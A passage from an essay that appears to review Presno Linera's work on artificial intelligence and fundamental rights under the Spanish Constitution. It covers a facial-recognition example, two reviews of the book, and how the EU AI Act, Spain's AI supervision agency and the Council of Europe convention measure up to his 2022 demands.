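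The article *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots* takes the opposite view, that the law very probably already has everything it needs. This seems right for now by Pérez García's own test of convenience. A robot without property cannot compensate anyone, and a manufacturer might prefer to have its product sued in its place. Granting robots fundamental rights would need a further reason, since convenience in making contracts does not give a machine privacy or a conscience to protect.

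### Duties, protected conduct and remedies

The rights bind every public authority, including regional governments, town councils and private contractors that exercise public powers. Article 9.1 also subjects citizens to the Constitution, but the companion article leaves open how directly fundamental rights bind them, since this depends on the private relationship. Presno Linera argues that the spread of AI should increase everyone's obligations. Developers, deployers and users would each be responsible for their own part, including harm they failed to prevent, and an authority that outsources a system would have to write its own obligations into the contract.

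The object of a right is what it protects, which may be an area of life such as privacy, a kind of conduct such as expressing an opinion, or freedom from an intrusion such as a search of one's home. The content of a right is the set of legal powers and duties that protect the object. AI threatens the object, and the legislator responds by adjusting the content. The article describes three ways to do this. The law can widen what people may do, for example by letting them use AI to organise a protest. It can also prohibit a practice or require the state to provide something, such as a special statute for data on political opinions.

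The chapter ends with guarantees, which are either institutions or court procedures. The institutions include the Defensor del Pueblo, the Spanish data protection agency, the European Data Protection Board and the national authorities that the 2021 proposal would have created. Gulías Piñeiro adds that the book discusses a possible European agency for robotics and AI.

### An illustration: live facial recognition at a demonstration

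A single case makes Presno Linera's scheme easier to follow. The following illustration uses his concepts, but he does not work through it in the companion article. A trade union calls a demonstration in a city square, and the police plan to install cameras whose software compares every passing face in real time with a list of wanted people.

The demonstrators, including any who wear an electronic eye, hold the rights. The union holds some too, because the article accepts that legal persons can enjoy freedom of assembly. These rights bind the police, the ministry or regional government that directs them, and the parliament that makes the rules. The company that supplies the software has obligations under its contract and is responsible for its share of any damage.

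The object of several rights is at stake. Article 21 protects peaceful assembly without prior authorisation, and Article 18 protects the demonstrators' image and personal data. Under Article 16.2, nobody has to declare an ideology, and a list of the people who attended a political demonstration comes close to revealing theirs. The paper also cites an October 2021 resolution on AI in criminal law in which the European Parliament recognised a right not to be identified unless the law requires it for compelling and legitimate reasons of public interest.

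For the content, Presno Linera favours a general prohibition with the exceptions in the 2021 proposal. Ni Loideain (2021) sets them out. The police could use live identification where it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
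- to detect, locate, identify or prosecute a suspect or perpetrator of certain offences, which the draft defined by reference to an earlier EU decision.

A wish to know who attends the demonstration fits none of these. But if the police have reason to think that a man wanted for murder will be in the crowd, they can invoke the third exception, and the software has to scan everyone in order to find him. Ni Loideain considers the purposes broadly defined and concludes that the draft contained no real ban for law enforcement. The example supports her. A thousand demonstrators lose their anonymity because of one suspect, and only the words "strictly necessary" stand in the way. A judge would have to ask whether officers could have found him by ordinary means. Presno Linera adopts the exceptions in the article without discussing this difficulty. (The AI Act's own prohibitions, including one on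 this police use, have applied since February 2025, as Cotino Hueso (2025) notes.)

The exception would not be enough by itself because, according to the article, Spain needs an organic law where AI affects the limits of fundamental rights or the guarantees against state interference. Judgment 76/2019 indicates that this law, rather than a police manual, would have to state the purpose and conditions of the scanning and set safeguards, such as how soon the police must delete the faces of people they are not looking for.

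A demonstrator who thinks the police have broken the rules can complain to the Defensor del Pueblo or the data protection agency, and can also go to court. She can use the fast special procedure for the breach of her constitutional rights, the ordinary one for other illegalities, or both at once. If the courts reject her claim, she can seek *amparo* from the Constitutional Court. The paper says that the special procedure covers the rights in Articles 14 to 30, which is slightly too broad, because it stops at Article 29, the end of the first section of Chapter 2. From Article 30, Article 53.2 adds only conscientious objection, and only for the *recurso de amparo*. This does not affect the demonstrator, who relies on Articles 16, 18 and 21.

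This assumes she knows that the cameras compared her face with a list. From the square, they look much the same as ordinary cameras, and if the software finds no match, nobody has a reason to contact her. The Portuguese duty to notify people covers only decisions that significantly affect them, so it might not help her either. An organic law would need to require the police to announce the scanning, or at least to report it afterwards to an authority that could bring the case on the demonstrators' behalf.

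## Reviews, later law and the author's later views, 2023–2026

### Two reviews from Oviedo

Both reviewers belonged to Presno Linera's own university, Oviedo, so their reviews are weak evidence of how constitutional lawyers elsewhere received the book. Pérez García published his review in the journal *Derechos y Libertades* in June 2023. Gulías Piñeiro, who held a grant in Oviedo's public law department, published hers in 2024 in *Diálogos jurídicos*, which the university hosts.

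Gulías Piñeiro raises no objections in her four-page review. She compares the book to a lighthouse and recommends it as a very useful guide for readers who want AI and fundamental rights to coexist in harmony. Most of the review summarises the chapters, so it is more useful as a record of the book's contents than as an assessment of it.

Pérez García is more critical, though his verdict sounds even warmer. He calls the book "perfect", meaning that it stays exactly within the limits of the handbook Presno Linera set out to write. He thinks a treatise on AI would have been futile and laughable, because the subject does not lend itself to one. This is a forgiving standard, since an omission such as the right to life is less serious in a handbook than in a treatise. He also warns that newcomers may struggle with the large amount of Spanish, European and foreign law in the second chapter, which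 is an awkward fault in a handbook.

Pérez García considers the last pages, on cyborgs and robots, the key to the book. He worries that AI may surpass humans on its own and leave behind the people who try to become more than human. But the section on who holds rights is only six pages long, so the emphasis is largely his own.

He ends by predicting that the book's analysis will last, although new legislation may replace much of the law it was based on.

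### From the 2021 proposal to the AI Act

According to *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea*, the European Parliament amended the 2021 proposal in June 2023, the same month the review appeared, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. The AI Act followed in June 2024.

The definition of AI that Presno Linera had adopted in the companion article has since been replaced. The new definition is discussed in Aba, Balaguer and colleagues (2025), *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales*, a survey in which seven constitutional lawyers answer the same six questions. One of them, Mario Hernández Ramos, lists the definition's elements as inputs, outputs, explicit or implicit objectives, inference, autonomy and adaptability. The 2021 text referred to objectives defined by human beings, so lawyers can no longer assume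 from the definition alone that somebody set a system's goal. This matters less than it might because the AI Act imposes duties on the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it, whoever chose the objective.

Lawmakers also added subjects to the law, including general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, for which the 2021 proposal had no separate rules. A 2024 article by Presno Linera and Meuwese has a section on these models.

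In the companion article, Presno Linera lists the binding rules he thought were missing in 2022, which allows a closer test of the forecast. The table compares his main demands with what lawmakers have done since.

| Demand in the companion article | Later law or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions with legal force | AI Act, Article 5 | Partly met |
| Duties for those who develop and use AI | AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Met in the text |
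| Assessment of the effect on rights before public authorities use high-risk AI | AI Act, Article 27 | Met in the text |
| Remedies against decisions made by AI | AI Act, Articles 85–87 | Partly met |
| A national supervisory authority | Spanish AI supervision agency, 2023 | Met, but its independence is in doubt |
| Spanish statutes for particular uses | Draft AI bill, March 2025 | Not met by a draft |
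| Rules on liability | EU proposal of 2022, later withdrawn | Not met |
| Rules for defence and security | AI Act leaves out military, defence and national security uses | Not met by the Act |
| A European legal framework that goes beyond ethics | AI Act; Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Met by the Act, partly by the convention |

"Met in the text" is a deliberate qualification, because a rule can be in the AI Act without applying yet. The Act's prohibitions already apply, but under the timetable adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply only from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a person cannot assume from the original date that they can rely on those duties in December 2026.

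### Prohibitions and duties

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans several practices, including systems that score people on their social behaviour and systems that infer employees' emotions at work. These are the "prohibitions" that Presno Linera wanted, but some are narrow. The ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, so it does not stop a shop from using cameras to guess which customers are angry.

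The ban on manipulation is wider but harder to apply. Suppose a party sends undecided voters a fabricated recording of its opponent. An authority would have to show that the party used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, which is easy enough here. It would also have to show that the technique substantially changed voters' behaviour or was meant to, that it appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, and that it caused considerable harm or was reasonably likely to. Because ballots are secret, the authority would have to infer much of this.

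The rules on high-risk systems come closer to what Presno Linera asked for. In *Encuesta*, his own copy of his survey answers, Cotino Hueso (2025) counts up to 25 high-risk purposes in eight groups. They include biometrics, employment, public benefits, police work, courts and elections, so they overlap considerably with the book's second chapter. Suppliers have to look for risks to fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They also have to reduce bias, keep technical records and make human supervision possible.

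Article 27 also requires an assessment before use. If a regional government wants to use software to screen applications for housing aid, it must describe how it will use the program, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups who may be affected and the specific harms they risk, explain how people will supervise the system, and set out what it will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. In 2022 Presno Linera could quote only a parliamentary resolution in support of such a duty. Spanish law offered little more. Cotino Hueso notes that a statute of that year provides only that assessments of discriminatory bias will be promoted.

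The AI Act does less for the family that applies for the aid. It lets people complain to a supervisory authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision about them. But such a complaint concerns the program, and the family still needs the ordinary courts to appeal against the refusal. The Act is addressed mainly to suppliers and users, and Cotino Hueso thinks it neglects the people affected. He cites another lawyer, López-Tarruella, who considers the right to an explanation still largely a good intention.

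Cotino Hueso also identifies a more serious gap in the AI Act, which regulates high-risk uses but does not supply the legal authority for them. A police force that wants to use such a system still needs a national or European statute with clear conditions and its own safeguards. He reports that courts in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Slovakia and Wales have rejected automated systems because the legislation behind them was not good enough. In his view, Spain's tax agency, social security treasury and labour inspectorate process data on a mass scale with far weaker safeguards than those in some laws that foreign courts struck down.

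This strongly supports the second half of Pérez García's forecast. The AI Act has replaced the 2021 proposal, but Presno Linera's argument from judgment 76/2019, that parliament itself must set the safeguards, applies equally to the Act. The argument also weighs against reading the Act as general permission to use the systems it lists.

### Spain's agency and its draft bill

Spain created its AI supervision agency, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023, before the AI Act was final. In the survey, Presno Linera points out that Spain was the first EU country to do so. He considers a specialised body reasonable because AI affects many rights besides data protection, and the data protection agency could not cover them all.

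Cotino Hueso is less satisfied. He argues that the closer an authority's work comes to fundamental rights, the more independent it must be, and that the rules governing AESIA do not meet this standard. The objection matters in practice because some of the systems that most need supervision belong to the state, and an agency that depends on the government may hesitate to stop a ministry from using one. Presno Linera quotes AESIA's powers to supervise and punish but does not discuss this weakness, although in 2022 he had insisted that supervisors' decisions must be open to challenge in court. Judicial review would help a company that AESIA had fined more than it would help people harmed by a system that AESIA never examined.

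In March 2025, the Spanish government also presented a draft law on the good use and governance of AI. In *¿Regular para innovar?*, Suarez Puga (2026) says the draft looks like a copy of the AI Act in the form of a national statute. If so, it would repeat the European rules without providing the separate legal authority that Cotino Hueso finds missing.

### Liability and the Council of Europe convention

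Later law has failed most clearly on liability. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. This would have helped claimants deal with opacity, a recurring problem in the book's second chapter. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software, but it deals with losses such as injury and damaged property, so it doesn't help a woman who loses a job offer because a program discriminates against her.

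The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, completed a framework convention on AI in 2024. As a treaty, it goes beyond ethics in that it can bind the states that ratify it. Presno Linera describes most of its provisions as obligations of result, which require states to ensure that the use of AI is compatible with human rights but let them choose the means. Cotino Hueso suspects that the convention's value may be more symbolic than legal, and takes the immediate signatures of Israel and the United States as a sign of how little it demands.

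In one respect, though, the convention goes further than existing EU data protection law. The EU rule on automated decisions covers those based *solely* on automated processing, while Cotino Hueso reads the convention's procedural safeguards as also covering decisions that AI significantly influences. This could matter when an official signs the final decision but nearly always follows the computer's recommendation. The convention leaves it to the states to turn the principle into a procedure that people can use.

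### The 2025 survey: does AI change the theory?

In the survey by Aba and colleagues, published in the journal *Teoría y Realidad Constitucional* in 2025, Presno Linera was asked whether AI changes how lawyers understand fundamental rights. He gave nearly the same answer as in 2022, partly in the same words. He expects no substantial change in the object or content of the rights, and still thinks AI transforms their objective dimension but not, "at least in its current state", the subjective one.

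Presno Linera now says more specifically what public authorities should do, which is to carry out the assessments in Article 27, teach people how AI works, and reform the statutes that regulate particular rights. Elections are his main example. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of interference through social media, especially TikTok, where thousands of fake accounts had reportedly appeared. He wants Spanish electoral law to state which uses of AI are allowed, which are offences, and what powers the electoral authorities have over them. In 2022 Spain's Supreme Court had already called the rules on those authorities' powers unsatisfactory, after a social network suspended a party's account during a campaign.

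Francisco Balaguer Callejón, who teaches constitutional law at Granada, sees a problem that this answer does not fully address. He writes that with AI "the algorithm replaces the procedure". When an official decides on a benefit, the applicant can submit documents, answer doubts and receive reasons, and each step gives her a chance to correct a mistake. A program can skip these steps and go straight from the data to the result. Balaguer wants lawyers to find ways to preserve the formal side of rights, and he does not think AI and procedure are incompatible.

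His point casts doubt on the claim that the subjective dimension has hardly changed. The applicant still has a right to go to court, but she no longer has the reasons and the record that the old procedure would have produced. Presno Linera can reply that the legislator must restore them, which fits his theory. But the assessment he favours takes place before the authority installs the program and doesn't give her a hearing when the authority refuses her claim.

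Cotino Hueso raises a different objection. He thinks the traditional picture of a right, in which one person defends her own interest against interference, is inadequate when AI harms whole groups, and he compares such harm to environmental damage. A slightly biased program may harm each of 100,000 applicants too little to justify a lawsuit, even though the total injustice is large. He is closer to Presno Linera on the remedy, because he also relies on the objective dimension to justify legislation. His criticism therefore weakens the idea that individual claims are adequate more than it weakens the call for new laws.

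### Are new constitutional rights necessary?

Presno Linera's position on new constitutional rights has shifted. In 2022 he wrote that the digital revolution might lead courts to read new powers into existing rights, or might even require constitutional amendments, as had begun to happen with neurorights in Chile. Gulías Piñeiro finds the same two possibilities in the book. Asked in the survey whether the Spanish Constitution needs a new right, Presno Linera answers no, at least for the moment.

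He supports this by taking the neurorights one at a time. Mental privacy already falls under privacy and data protection in Article 18. Articles 15 and 16, on physical and moral integrity and freedom of ideology, can protect personal identity. Equality in Article 14 covers bias and unfair access to mental enhancement. For free will, he turns first to the free development of personality in Article 10.1, then to several specific rights.

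The argument works well for privacy and discrimination but is weaker for free will, because Article 10 cannot support an *amparo* appeal by itself. Hernández Ramos recognises this difficulty and suggests that people might be given a legal action of their own when AI undermines their dignity or autonomy. Cotino Hueso mostly agrees with Presno Linera and says Chile's reform attracted more attention than it deserved, but he grants that it prompted a more interesting and concrete interpretation by the Chilean court.

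José Tudela Aranda, whose conversation with Presno Linera gave rise to the book, disagrees with him about constitutional reform. Tudela Aranda thinks it is too early to amend the Constitution, but he would eventually like a new chapter with general principles on AI, a right to transparency, and commitments to equality and digital education. He thinks the two main parties could agree on it fairly easily. Cotino Hueso calls constitutional reform in Spain extraordinarily difficult, which is a good practical reason to begin with statutes, as Presno Linera proposes.

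### Precaution and progress

Cotino Hueso also wants lawyers to recognise a constitutional duty to promote technological progress, an idea he credits to Juan Francisco Sánchez Barrilao. The state would have to make it easier to use AI where it improves people's lives, and citizens might one day claim a "right to AI" in health, education or justice.

A duty of progress is in tension with the precautionary principle on which Presno Linera relied in 2022. If a program may detect cancer earlier but its error rate is uncertain, precaution allows the legislator to restrict it until doctors know more. A duty of progress would make the legislator count the patients who might die during the delay. Cotino Hueso is right that constitutional lawyers tend to neglect the harm that delay can cause. But the constitutional provision closest to such a duty, Article 44.2 on promoting science, is among the weaker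 principles of Chapter 3, so it could hardly override a fundamental right. Cotino Hueso doesn't ask for that, as he wants the law to encourage AI while also directing and containing it.

### A less trusting view of European law

Presno Linera has become more critical of EU regulation. He accepted the 2021 proposal's exceptions for police facial recognition without much discussion, but in the survey he finds the AI Act's prohibitions "somewhat disappointing", partly because they sometimes give way to security policy. He adds that existing law already covered some of the prohibitions, such as those on discriminatory systems. He considers the Act's treatment of high-risk systems reasonable.

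More broadly, he complains that the AI Act serves the market first. He counts 96 references to fundamental rights, 51 of them in the preamble, against 356 uses of the word "market". The count is weak evidence because routine terms such as "placing on the market" and "market surveillance" inflate the market figure. The preamble's opening statement that the regulation aims to improve the internal market is better evidence for his view. In Presno Linera (2025), *Il Regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale*, he writes that the negotiations were not immune to pressure from technology companies. In the title of a 2025 study in the Revista Española de Derecho Constitucional, he asks whether the Act guarantees the market or defends rights.

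Balaguer offers the best defence of the Act. He argues that the EU can control global companies because it has the power to regulate its market, and that many conflicts over rights now arise between companies and consumers. Hernández Ramos adds that the Act's legal basis is the EU's powers over data protection and the internal market, so its drafters could not have written a general charter of rights.

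That explains the form of the law, but it does not answer all of Presno Linera's objections. He points out that companies may export systems whose use the EU prohibits. A European firm could sell a factory abroad software that reads workers' emotions, even though a factory in Asturias may not use it. Balaguer's defence does not apply to the foreign factory's workers, because they are outside the market that the EU protects.
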